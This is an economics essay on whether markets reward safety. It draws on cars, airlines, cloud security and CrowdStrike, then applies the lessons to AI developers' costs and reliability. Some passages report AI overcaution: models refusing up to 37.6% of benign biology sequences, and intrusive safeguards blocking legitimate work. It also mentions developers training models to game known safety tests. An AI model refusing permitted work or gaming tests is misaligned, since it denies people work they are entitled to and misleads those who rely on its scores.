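Buyers could see a seat belt but couldn't tell how strong it was. As carmakers began to offer belts, the number of belt manufacturers rose from about eight to more than a hundred, with no agreed standard. Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, bought 39 brands in early 1956, and two-thirds failed its tests, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac sold as options. This was Akerlof's problem in a new market. A standard could have helped, but the carmakers' trade association opposed an early attempt to write one.

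Congress passed a car safety law in 1966, and federal rules required seat belts in new cars from 1968. Yet only about one in seven Americans wore them in 1984, the year New York became the first state to require it. Buyers' indifference to safety was therefore real, even if Ford's managers exaggerated it.

### Volvo and crash-test ratings

Volvo is the usual counterexample. Its engineer Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point belt, which the company introduced in 1959 and let other carmakers copy without charge. Volvo gave up exclusive use of the belt but gained a reputation for safety that it has advertised ever since. That reputation has supported a lasting but small business, with roughly 1% of the world's car sales. Some buyers will clearly pay for a safe image, but it is harder to tell how much of Volvo's price they pay for safety and how much for comfort or Swedish design.

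Published crash tests let people who knew nothing about engineering see how safe a car was. The US government began releasing results in 1979, from crashes at 35 miles an hour, 5 more than the legal standard required. It turned them into star ratings in the 1990s. In Europe, the testing programme Euro NCAP gave the Rover 100 one star in 1997. Sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making the car within a year. The design dated from 1980 and was near the end of its life anyway, but bad ratings rarely affect a product so quickly.

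Ratings also changed how companies designed cars. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars were rated acceptable or better. Manufacturers then strengthened the side that the test measured, and scores rose. In 2016 the institute tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did as well.

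### What recalls cost shareholders

Economists usually estimate the cost of a safety failure with an event study. They compare the company's share price after the news with the price they would have expected from the wider market's movements, and treat the difference as investors' estimate of the profits the company will lose.

In 1985, Jarrell and Peltzman studied recalls of cars and drugs and found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recalls, which suggested that the market was punishing companies for selling unsafe products. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly corrected the car data in 1988 and found little evidence of such losses. In *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, Stephan used a larger sample of 201 US recalls from 1980 to 2016 and found no statistically significant effect on share prices over two or five days on either side of the announcement. The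 state of the wider market made no significant difference either.

The later results are more convincing, at least for ordinary recalls. Carmakers now announce recalls so often that investors probably learn very little from most of them. A few recalls may still be very expensive, and an average can hide them. But such a loss is a weak deterrent unless managers expect it when they approve the design. If they think there is a one in ten chance of a recall that would cut the share price by 1%, the expected loss is only 0.1% of the company's value, and cheaper parts might easily save that much.

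### Airlines after a crash

Airline passengers can see how much legroom they have but not how well the plane is maintained, though they do hear about crashes. In the year to September 1989, the *New York Times* ran 51 front-page stories on the dangers of commercial jets and seven on cancer, according to a count reproduced in *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of the economics of airline safety.

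*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) and an event study by Mitchell and Maloney (1989) measured what crashes cost an airline's shareholders. Mitchell and Maloney separated crashes that pilots caused from crashes that were not the airline's fault. Rose gives both studies' results in 1990 dollars.

| Study | Fatal accidents | Fall in share value, first day | Over two days | Average loss |
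|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borenstein and Zimmerman | 62 with passengers aboard, 1962–85 | 1.3% | 1.5% | $12 million |
| Mitchell and Maloney, pilot error | 34, 1964–87 | 1.6% | 2.3% | $22–31 million |
| Mitchell and Maloney, airline not at fault | 22, 1964–87 | About half as large, very uncertain | About half as large, very uncertain | Not given |

Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors mark down an airline's shares after a crash only if the airline was at fault. Rose is less sure, because the samples of at-fault and other crashes are too small to rule out that investors reacted the same way to both. Higher insurance premiums explain a third to a half of the loss in share value after crashes caused by pilot error, so lost customers can explain at most the rest.

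Borenstein and Zimmerman describe the losses as statistically significant but quite small compared with the total cost of an accident to society. If a crash kills 100 people, a $12 million loss is $120,000 per death. Insurers pay the victims' families separately, but the airline bears that expense mainly through its premiums.

Passengers reacted weakly too. Before 1978, when the US government still controlled fares and routes, a crash had virtually no effect on demand for the airline. After 13 later crashes, airlines lost an estimated 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, spread over four months. That would mean an average revenue loss of more than $100 million, but the estimate is very imprecise. Rose points out that it doesn't fit the much smaller fall in share prices, and that competitors gained hardly any customers. If the estimate were right, most of the passengers who avoided the airline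 must not have flown at all.

Even precise figures might not show whether reputation keeps airlines safe. Rose explains that a small reaction to a crash could have two opposite explanations. Passengers may be so poorly informed that airlines don't worry about losing them. Or airlines may worry so much about losing passengers that none cuts corners, in which case a crash is mostly bad luck and gives customers no reason to leave. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein found large share price movements after accidents but attributed them to investors making short-term bets on airline shares. In their view, such movements don't directly motivate airlines to be safer.

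### Why airlines rarely advertise safety

Similar airlines in the same region usually have indistinguishable safety records and don't mention their rivals' records in advertisements. Economic theory suggests that some airlines should instead offer exceptional safety at a high fare, and others less safety at a lower fare, because companies with different products can avoid a price war. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, attributes the airlines' behavior mainly to poor information. Airlines conclude that passengers wouldn't notice extra care and so wouldn't pay for it.

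An airline in Savage's model still buys a good deal of safety for its own sake. Let S be the probability that a flight has no crash, e(S) the cost of precautions for the flight and D what a crash would cost the airline. The expected cost is

e(S) + (1 − S)D.

Each improvement in safety costs an airline more than the last, so the total of its safety spending and crash losses is lowest when a little more safety would cost exactly as much as the crash losses it prevents. The loss from a crash includes the aircraft, compensation, higher insurance premiums and lost business. If a court or an insurer increases that loss, the airline buys more safety even though passengers can't see the difference.

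An airline's financial health also seems to affect its safety. In an earlier study of 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986, Rose found that when an airline's operating margin was five percentage points higher, its total accident rate the next year was about 5% lower and its fatal accident rate more than 15% lower. The link was strongest for small and medium-sized airlines. Among the very largest, higher profits went with more reported incidents. Good management might produce both profits and safety, so this doesn't prove that financially weak airlines skimp on safety. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a company under financial pressure will protect its safety budget just because a crash would be expensive.

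The safety record of new airlines is also relevant to the fear that careless newcomers will undercut careful AI developers. New airlines that entered the US market after deregulation had total accident rates no higher than those of established airlines. Their rate of fatal accidents was higher in 1979–85, at 0.90 per million departures against 0.22 for established airlines, but only a few of the new airlines had any. One explanation for the good overall record is that regulators watched newly certified airlines more closely. Jagadeesan and colleagues instead assume, in their model of AI competition, that newcomers get less scrutiny.

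Tighter rules had a clearer effect on small commuter airlines. In 1978 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required better pilot qualifications, training and maintenance. Passenger deaths per million boardings fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, mostly because there were fewer accidents from equipment failure, pilot error and weather, the causes the rules addressed. Commuter airlines that flew as part of the system run by Allegheny, a larger airline, had already matched the jets' safety record. Allegheny's greater reputation may have helped by giving it more to protect, but Rose treats the case only as evidence that a carrier's own investment matters.

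### When the customer can't leave

Aircraft makers sell to airlines, which employ engineers and know far more about aircraft than passengers. Aircraft sales should therefore be a good test of whether informed buyers punish a company for making an unsafe product.

In May 1979 a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. The manufacturer's shares lost about 10% in four days, and another 10% when the FAA withdrew the aircraft's certificate, which grounded every DC-10 in the country. Passengers did not systematically avoid the DC-10 in the following six months, according to a study of 18 routes. After another DC-10 crash in 1989, one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it for the first two weeks, but bookings were within 10% of normal after eight weeks. The manufacturer's shares hardly reacted to the 1989 crash. Rose suspects that investors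 in 1979 may have feared the regulator's next orders more than any loss of reputation.

Safety failures in the 737 MAX cost Boeing much more. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and a flight-control system designed by Boeing helped cause both. Regulators grounded the aircraft, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion, much of it compensation for airlines that could not fly their planes or take delivery of new ones.

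Those airlines were angry, but few could easily switch manufacturers. Airbus was the only other large maker of comparable jets, and it had years of orders to fill. An airline that flies only 737s would also have had to retrain its pilots and mechanics. Ryanair ordered another 75 of the aircraft in December 2020, within weeks of the FAA's decision to let it fly again. Boeing paid heavily because regulators grounded the aircraft and its customers had the contracts and bargaining power to obtain compensation.

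### Security as a condition of sale

Microsoft also had customers who found it hard to leave. In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through its web server software, and the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to look for alternatives. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", telling them to put security ahead of new features when the two conflicted. Microsoft then halted much of its work on Windows for weeks so that thousands of developers could train and look for flaws. This security work probably helped Microsoft keep its business customers, but nobody can reliably measure how much. Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers before and after the work.

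Cloud computing made the problem worse for buyers, because their data now sat in buildings they couldn't inspect. Many asked vendors for an audit under SAS 70, even though accountants had written that standard to check controls that affected a client's financial statements. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced a more suitable report, SOC 2, in 2011. An independent auditor examines a vendor's controls for security and, if the vendor chooses, for availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

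No general US law requires a SOC 2 report, but corporate buyers began to insist on one, and a vendor without it can lose the sale before anybody discusses the product. The vendor chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has an incentive to be lenient, as with any certificate that the seller commissions.

FedRAMP, which the White House budget office set up in December 2011, did something similar for sales to the US government. Cloud services have to meet a common set of security controls, and once one agency approves a service, others can reuse the approval. Congress wrote the programme into law in 2022. Getting approved is expensive and slow, but vendors can't sell to this market without it.

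### Data breaches and the CrowdStrike outage

A buyer may learn only after a breach that a certified vendor was insecure. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan found in 2004 that companies lost about 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach, while security companies gained about 1.4%. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang found in 2006 that breaches of personal data caused a smaller loss, which stopped being statistically significant after a few days. Many breaches mainly hurt the people whose records leak, so the company's profits may hardly change unless those people sue or leave.

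The worst failure at a security company in recent years was an outage. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, whose software protects business computers from attack, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The cause and the company responsible were obvious within hours, so conditions for market discipline were close to ideal.

CrowdStrike's sales suffered at first. In the first full quarter after the outage, the yearly value of its subscriptions (annual recurring revenue) grew by about $153 million, compared with $223 million in the same quarter a year earlier. The company also gave customers discounts, which *CrowdStrike (CRWD)*, from the investor newsletter Stock Market Nerd, describes as temporary. But most customers stayed, and CrowdStrike reported that it kept about 97% of its subscription revenue, not counting any extra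 purchases.

By late 2025 it had more than recovered. CrowdStrike (2025) reported $265 million of net new recurring revenue for the quarter that ended in October. A year later the figure was $419 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). Net retention was 115% in January 2026, according to Market Inference's *CrowdStrike's Fiscal 2026 ARR Hits $5.3B* (2026), meaning that customers from a year earlier were together paying 15% more, even after accounting for those who had left. CrowdStrike (2026) said in August that retention had risen further, and its chief executive attributed the strong quarter to companies' need to secure their AI.

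Customers may have decided that one bad update didn't outweigh years of good protection. Switching would also have meant replacing software on every computer they owned, and the discounts rewarded them for waiting. Demand for security was growing quickly, so CrowdStrike might have grown faster without the outage. The people stuck in airports had no contract with the company. Some filed class actions, which CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* describes along with another lawsuit that a court dismissed in January 2026.

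### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Safety sold best in these industries when buyers could compare products on it. Crash ratings worked because independent testers ran the same test on every car and published results shoppers could understand. Public benchmarks do something similar for the reliability of AI models, but typical customers have nothing comparable for misuse prevention or catastrophic risk. If they did, developers might improve only what the tests measured, as carmakers did when they left the SUVs' passenger sides weak. The temptation would be greater for AI developers, because training a model to do well on a known test is cheaper than rebuilding a chassis.

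Safety also sold more easily when it protected the buyer. Ford's seat belts protected the driver who ordered them, and a cloud customer that insists on SOC 2 is protecting its own data. A business that buys a more accurate AI model is also protecting itself, but misuse prevention mostly protects strangers, like a car bonnet designed to be softer on pedestrians.

Buyers learned most where failures were frequent and easy to trace. About 40,000 people a year died on US roads in the 1950s, enough for researchers to work out which parts of a car were injuring people. Airline crashes were so rare that economists with more than 20 years of data still argued about whether passengers cared about safety. AI errors are common enough for a business to count, but the business may not know whether the model or its own software caused them. There might be no precedents for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe.

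AI customers can probably switch suppliers more easily than airlines or CrowdStrike's customers can. A company that has designed its software for switching can often send its requests to a different model within days. Switching is harder if the company has spent months adjusting its prompts and tests to one model, or if every acceptable rival has the same fault.

Where buyers couldn't see how safe a product was or couldn't switch suppliers, the strongest pressure came from organizations that could keep the product out of use or off the market, such as the FAA or the US government as a cloud customer. Regulated companies and governments have begun to ask AI vendors for certificates too, but those cover only what an auditor can check. Taking an AI model out of use also depends on who controls it. A developer can withdraw a model in minutes if it runs on the developer's own servers, but nobody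 can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

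## What safety costs a model developer

AI developers bear several kinds of safety costs at once, so they can't give a single figure as Ford could when it priced its extra safety equipment at $25 a car. They hire researchers and buy computing power. Safety training can make a model less capable, and safeguards can make each answer slower or more expensive. Developers also launch some models late, sell some to fewer people, and lose some customers who won't accept their terms. Researchers have mostly measured the loss of capability, but Anthropic's filings suggest that late launches and lost customers cost a large developer more than running the safeguards does.

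### Staff and computing power

Large developers rarely publish what they spend on safety research, but safety researchers' salaries are probably a small part of their costs. If a company of Anthropic's size employed 1,000 safety researchers at $1 million a year each, it would spend $1 billion a year on them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, put Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion for the three months to September 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. The salaries would be about 1.5% of that annual revenue.

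Computing power for safety research may be harder to get. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Such promises are therefore weak evidence of how much computing power a company gives to safety research.

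### Capability lost in training

In 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (the InstructGPT paper). They took GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, and trained it on people's ratings of its answers. The model then did worse on several standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and translation from French. The researchers called this an "alignment tax".

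Mixing some of the original text prediction back into the new training reduced the performance losses on all of these tests without making people like the answers less. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged behind it on the others.

The tax was small compared with what OpenAI gained. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original with 175 billion. Harmlessness was only one of the aims, and the same training made the model much easier to sell, so counting the whole expense as a cost of safety would be misleading.

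Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety training can interfere with that reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes models that researchers trained first to reason and then to be safe. Learning to reason made the models less safe. Safety training restored safety but lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Examples that taught the models to refuse outright restored more safety than a gentler set called SafeChain, but also lowered accuracy more. The paper concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable when the two kinds of training come one after the other.

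*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) gives sizes for two small open models. The researchers added a component whose strength they could adjust, so they could compare the same model with the alignment turned off and turned up high. These are the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, off | Llama 3.1 8B, high | Qwen2.5 7B, off | Qwen2.5 7B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 59.8 | 60.0 | 71.4 | 69.3 |
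| CMMLU (a Chinese equivalent) | 47.6 | 48.0 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.0 | 54.7 | 82.2 | 65.5 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 54.3 | 61.1 | 56.4 | 61.1 |

The paper's description of the loss of reasoning ability as slight fits Llama but not Qwen, which lost a fifth of its mathematics score. Llama's exam scores hardly changed, and both models became more truthful. Whether a customer would notice the loss depends on the model and on what the customer uses it for.

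*SAVeR²* (2026) presents a training method meant to avoid the tax. The method first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards answers that can be checked automatically. The paper defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the level before safety training, or zero if there is no drop. This is easy to measure but can understate the developer's loss. If a model gained two points during a month of safety training but would have gained five from a month of mathematics, the developer gave up three points, but the tax is zero under this definition.

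These recent experiments all used models that outsiders can retrain. The leading developers don't sell versions of their models without safety training, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for those models. These developers may well lose less from safety training, since they can try many mixtures of training data before a launch, as OpenAI did in 2022.

### Slower and more expensive answers

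A developer can also leave the model unchanged and screen its traffic for misuse with classifiers, which are usually smaller models. One classifier checks what the user sends and another checks what the model writes.

According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic's first published classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attempts to get harmful answers from 86% to 4.4%. But they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic estimates that its newer system adds only about 1% to computing. Over a month of traffic, that system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

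Developers save computing by screening in stages. A classifier that uses little computing checks all traffic and passes only what looks suspicious to a better one, so anything the first misses never reaches the second. Some improvements don't have this drawback. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's system, reports that training on examples of harmless topics as well as harmful ones made the classifiers over 40% more robust. They could distinguish the two more accurately, which also helped keep false alarms low.

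At 1% of the cost of running models, the computing bill is modest. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of that had gone on running models, 1% would be $175 million for the quarter. The cost may be higher for newer systems that do more. OpenAI monitors its Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, and *Exstill* reports that the company calls the computing cost significant, without giving a number.

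The cost of false alarms is harder to estimate, because they fall on a few customers. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models had to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the benign sequences, Opus 4.8 with 6.6% and Haiku 4.5 with none. A biology company whose work falls in the sensitive area can take little reassurance from an average of one false alarm in 2,000. The same test shows how much a developer can gain by making refusals more accurate. Opus refused far fewer harmless sequences than Sonnet but a similar share of the toxins (76% against 83%, a difference that could easily be chance). Haiku refused none of the toxins or the harmless sequences.

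Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had much more intrusive safeguards than the 0.05% figure suggests. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* reports that over 95% of sessions ran at full capability. In the rest, safer models handled the risky queries, not all of which were harmless. Customers complained, and in its next version Anthropic cut interventions on medical and biological questions by 85%, and on cybersecurity by roughly 60% for some users, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That week, by contrast, OpenAI warned its customers that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks.

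A safeguard that affects almost no traffic can still harm its developer. Anthropic planned to weaken some of Fable 5's answers about AI research without telling the user, to slow the use of AI to improve AI. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but any customer could have wondered whether its own answers were among them. The programmer Simon Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies, and Anthropic dropped the policy after an outcry from researchers.

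### What a month's delay costs

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The prospectus also reports that model versions released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. Because customers move to new models this quickly, delaying a release is expensive, and the revenue figures allow a rough estimate of the cost.

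Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Recent model versions therefore brought in at least $13.6 billion, or about $4.5 billion a month. A month's delay would have cost that much only if customers had bought nothing from Anthropic while they waited. Most would have kept using older versions, so the cost must be much lower.

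It is more realistic to suppose that a delay puts revenue from the new versions one month behind. Anthropic's total revenue grew by 47% in the quarter, or about 13.6% a month. If revenue from recent versions grew at the same rate, running a month late would make it about 12% lower:

(1 − 1/1.136) × $4.5 billion ≈ $540 million.

Anthropic loses $540 million for each month it stays a month behind, so it loses that amount only once if it catches up straight away. If every later model is also late and revenue keeps growing, the loss recurs every month and gets larger.

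The estimate assumes that all the recent versions are late, that rivals keep to their own schedules and that no customer leaves for good. Delaying just one model would cost less, and losing customers permanently would cost more. The estimate also depends heavily on the growth rate. At the second quarter's 144%, it would be about $1.2 billion.

At Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15%, $540 million of revenue brings in about $80 million of profit. The lost profit could be that small because Anthropic was buying short-term computing at high prices, and with fewer sales it could have bought less. If it had to pay the computing bills anyway, the lost profit would be much closer to the full $540 million.

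Even so, a one-month delay would cost a developer at least as much in lost revenue as it would spend on nine months of classifiers that use 1% of its computing. Anthropic's delay of over a month while it strengthened its protection against theft may have cost less than this, because it affected the training of a base model and later work could have made up some of the time. OpenAI has accepted delays too, saying in August 2026 that it had paused some training work to deal with safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic saw no need to do the same, so OpenAI could not count on its closest rival to slow down with it.

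### Holding back Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in internal tests. Anthropic decided not to make it generally available because its abilities had increased so much, and offered it to selected partners for defensive security work. About 50 organisations had access, according to AllMind's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. They paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Anthropic gave away $100 million in credits.

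The sales Anthropic gave up by restricting Mythos are hard to estimate. At second-quarter revenue, each 1% of extra revenue from a general release would have been worth about $39 million a month. But besides safety, Anthropic cited limited computing power as a reason for the restriction, and Mythos was very expensive to run, so the company might not have been able to serve many more customers. Its revenue still grew by 144% in the quarter when it held the model back.

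Anthropic also had little reason to worry that rivals would catch up during the delay. Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* reported that Anthropic expected other developers to need six to 12 months to release comparable models. A two-month delay costs a company with that lead far less than it costs one whose competitors are about to launch.

The general public had to wait until June 9 for Anthropic to release Fable 5. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company described the model's capabilities as similar to those of Mythos Preview. Three days later Anthropic had to withdraw it because the US government had ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. Access returned on July 1, according to JetStream's *AI Advisory* (2026). The sales lost in those weeks were therefore not a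 cost of Anthropic's own precautions.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, as still available only to approved partners, while anyone can buy Fable 5.2. Anthropic therefore still forgoes some sales, mainly to customers who need what Fable's safeguards block and can't get approval to use Mythos. These customers are probably far fewer than those who waited in April and May. In September, OpenAI similarly said it would initially limit Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

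### Customers who refuse the terms

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's prospectus discusses the 30-day data retention rule that came with Fable 5. The rule was for safety monitoring, and Anthropic has denied that it wanted the data for training.

The company warned in its August risk report, which Axios quoted, that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Its competitor OpenAI did not follow. It kept offering approved business customers its most capable models without data retention, and previewed a way to look for misuse across many requests without its staff reading them.

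Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. So did the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark and did not want to expose its private test questions. Anthropic therefore lost a verified score it could have shown other buyers. But customers with zero-retention agreements could keep using older Claude models, so Anthropic often lost an upgrade rather than the whole account. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the company's September decision to drop the requirement to pushback from these businesses.

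Anthropic also risks losing revenue by turning away customers who break its rules. Customers it identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some of these breaches may have had little to do with safety, and Anthropic does not predict in the filing that it will lose all of this revenue.

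Anthropic expanded its enforcement against misuse in August and September and expects the accounts involved to make up a shrinking share of its revenue. It warned investors that this could slow revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). It also warned that some users may return through replacement accounts, in which case Anthropic would keep earning money from customers it had tried to remove.

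## How errors and outages limit what AI is worth to a business

Reliability affects revenue more directly than other parts of safety do, because the customer is the one who loses money when a model misreads an invoice. How much customers will pay for reliability depends largely on whether they can stop checking the model's work.

### When a human check is worth its cost

Suppose a task done correctly is worth v to a business, before subtracting the price of the model. The model makes an error with probability e, and an uncaught error costs the business L, including the value of the spoiled work. If nobody checks the output, the task is worth v − eL on average.

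A person can check each result at a cost of c and catches a share s of the errors. If fixing a caught error costs nothing extra, the task is then worth v − c − e(1 − s)L. Comparing the two, checking pays as long as

e × s × L > c.

If an uncaught error costs $200 and a $5 check catches 90% of errors, checking pays while the model's error rate is above 5/(0.9 × 200), or about 2.8%. These are the results for a task worth $20:

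| Error rate | Value without a check | Value with a check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10.00 | $14.00 | Check |
| 2% | $16.00 | $14.60 | Don't check |
| 0.5% | $19.00 | $14.90 | Don't check |

When a better model cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.5%, a company gains only 90 cents a task if it keeps checking everything, but $5 if it stops checking. Most of the better model's value therefore comes from no longer needing a person to check the work.

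A company with a million such tasks a year would pay up to $5 million more for the model with a 0.5% error rate than for the one with a 5% rate. But the vendor may not be able to charge that much. If a rival sells a model with a 2% error rate, the 0.5% model is worth only $3 more per task than the rival's.

When errors cost more, a model has to be more reliable before people can stop checking its work. At $2,000 per error, the threshold falls to an error rate of about 0.28%, and even the best model in the table still needs checking. Reliability remains valuable when people check the work, because they miss some errors. With checking, the task is worth $5 at an error rate of 5% and $14 at 0.5%.

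A company also needs evidence of the error rate before it stops checking results. If it examines about 110 results thoroughly and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.8%. To show that the rate is below 0.28%, it would need about 1,100 results without an error. It should probably repeat this check whenever the developer replaces the model, which now happens every few months.

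People may also check less carefully when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer reads 200 results on average to find one mistake. If a bored reviewer catches only half the errors, the threshold in the example rises to 5%. The company should then stop checking at a higher error rate, but only because its checks catch fewer mistakes.

### What errors and rework cost in practice

Courts provide some of the best public evidence of expensive AI errors, because judges write down what went wrong. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court ordered more than $110,000 in sanctions against lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

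If looking up each of those 23 items had cost $50, the lawyers would have spent $1,150 to avoid a penalty almost 100 times as large. But most invented citations probably lead to much smaller penalties or none, which may be why some lawyers still skip the check. More lawyers were using models, and opponents and judges had learned to look for fake cases, so the eightfold rise doesn't mean that models became less reliable.

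Consultants have made the same mistake. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of a A$440,000 contract with the Australian government after an academic found invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment in its report on the welfare system. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model for part of the work. The refund was small for a firm of its size, but newspapers around the world covered the story, and the embarrassment may have hurt Deloitte more than the refund did.

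Errors that never become public take up employees' time. BetterUp, a coaching company, and researchers at Stanford surveyed 1,150 US employees in 2025. In the previous month, 40% had received AI-made work that looked finished but was not good enough to use, and they said each case took almost two hours to deal with. At $50 an hour, that costs about $100, so the $200 in the example above is not extreme for ordinary office work. A survey by the software company Workday, published in January 2026, found that rework used up nearly 40% of the time that employees saved with AI.

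These figures are rough, because employees estimated their own time and both companies sell services for managing staff. The surveys also don't show how much of the rework a better model would have prevented. Some of it comes from people who give a model poor instructions and forward the result without reading it.

### How errors add up over long tasks

Reliability is worth more when a business uses agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a company database to carry out tasks with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single failure spoils the task, a task with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Raising the success rate of each step from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises the success rate of a 50-step task from about 60% to 95%.

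Suppose again that a failure costs $200. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% saves $1.80 on average for a one-step task and about $69 for a 50-step task, almost 40 times as much.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) relates the length of task a model can complete to p, its accuracy on each step. The number of steps it can complete half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of one percentage point that looks trivial on a test of single questions can therefore double the length of the jobs a customer can hand over.

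Researchers often measure AI agents by the length of the tasks they complete 50% of the time, where length is how long the task would take a human. Few businesses would accept that success rate without checking the work. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of work, an agent that completes half of its ten-hour tasks reaches 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than about nine minutes. Real tasks don't follow this formula exactly, but an agent that does well on long tasks may still need supervision, even on much shorter ones.

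The simple formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and permanent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* finds that models' accuracy changes during a long task and that models may correct their own mistakes. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step notices and repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of its steps leave lasting damage, and it completes a 50-step task about 90% of the time instead of 60%.

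Recovering from errors takes time and computing. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. The customer usually pays for all of them, because developers charge by the token. *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, by the payment card company Ramp, notes that Anthropic earns more when businesses buy more tokens. Ramp mainly worries that this encourages developers to push expensive models, but developers also earn money from failed attempts until customers compare the cost of finished tasks instead of the price of tokens.

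Some errors can't be undone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside its own work: it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Someone can restore the account's old name, but the recipient has already seen the message.

In this example, reviewing all 98 actions at $5 each would cost $490, while reviewing only the two risky ones would cost $10. A business can get useful work from a fairly unreliable agent if its software identifies the risky actions and holds them for approval. This reduces how much the business would pay for a better model, at least for tasks with few risky actions.

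### Hallucination rates

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the most closely watched figures on how often models guess. Its test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models can't search the web or use other tools. They are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

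Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate leaves out every question that a model answered correctly and measures the share of the rest that it got wrong. A model that gets 90 out of 100 questions right and ten wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. One that gets ten right, gets nine wrong and abstains on the other 81 has a rate of 10%.

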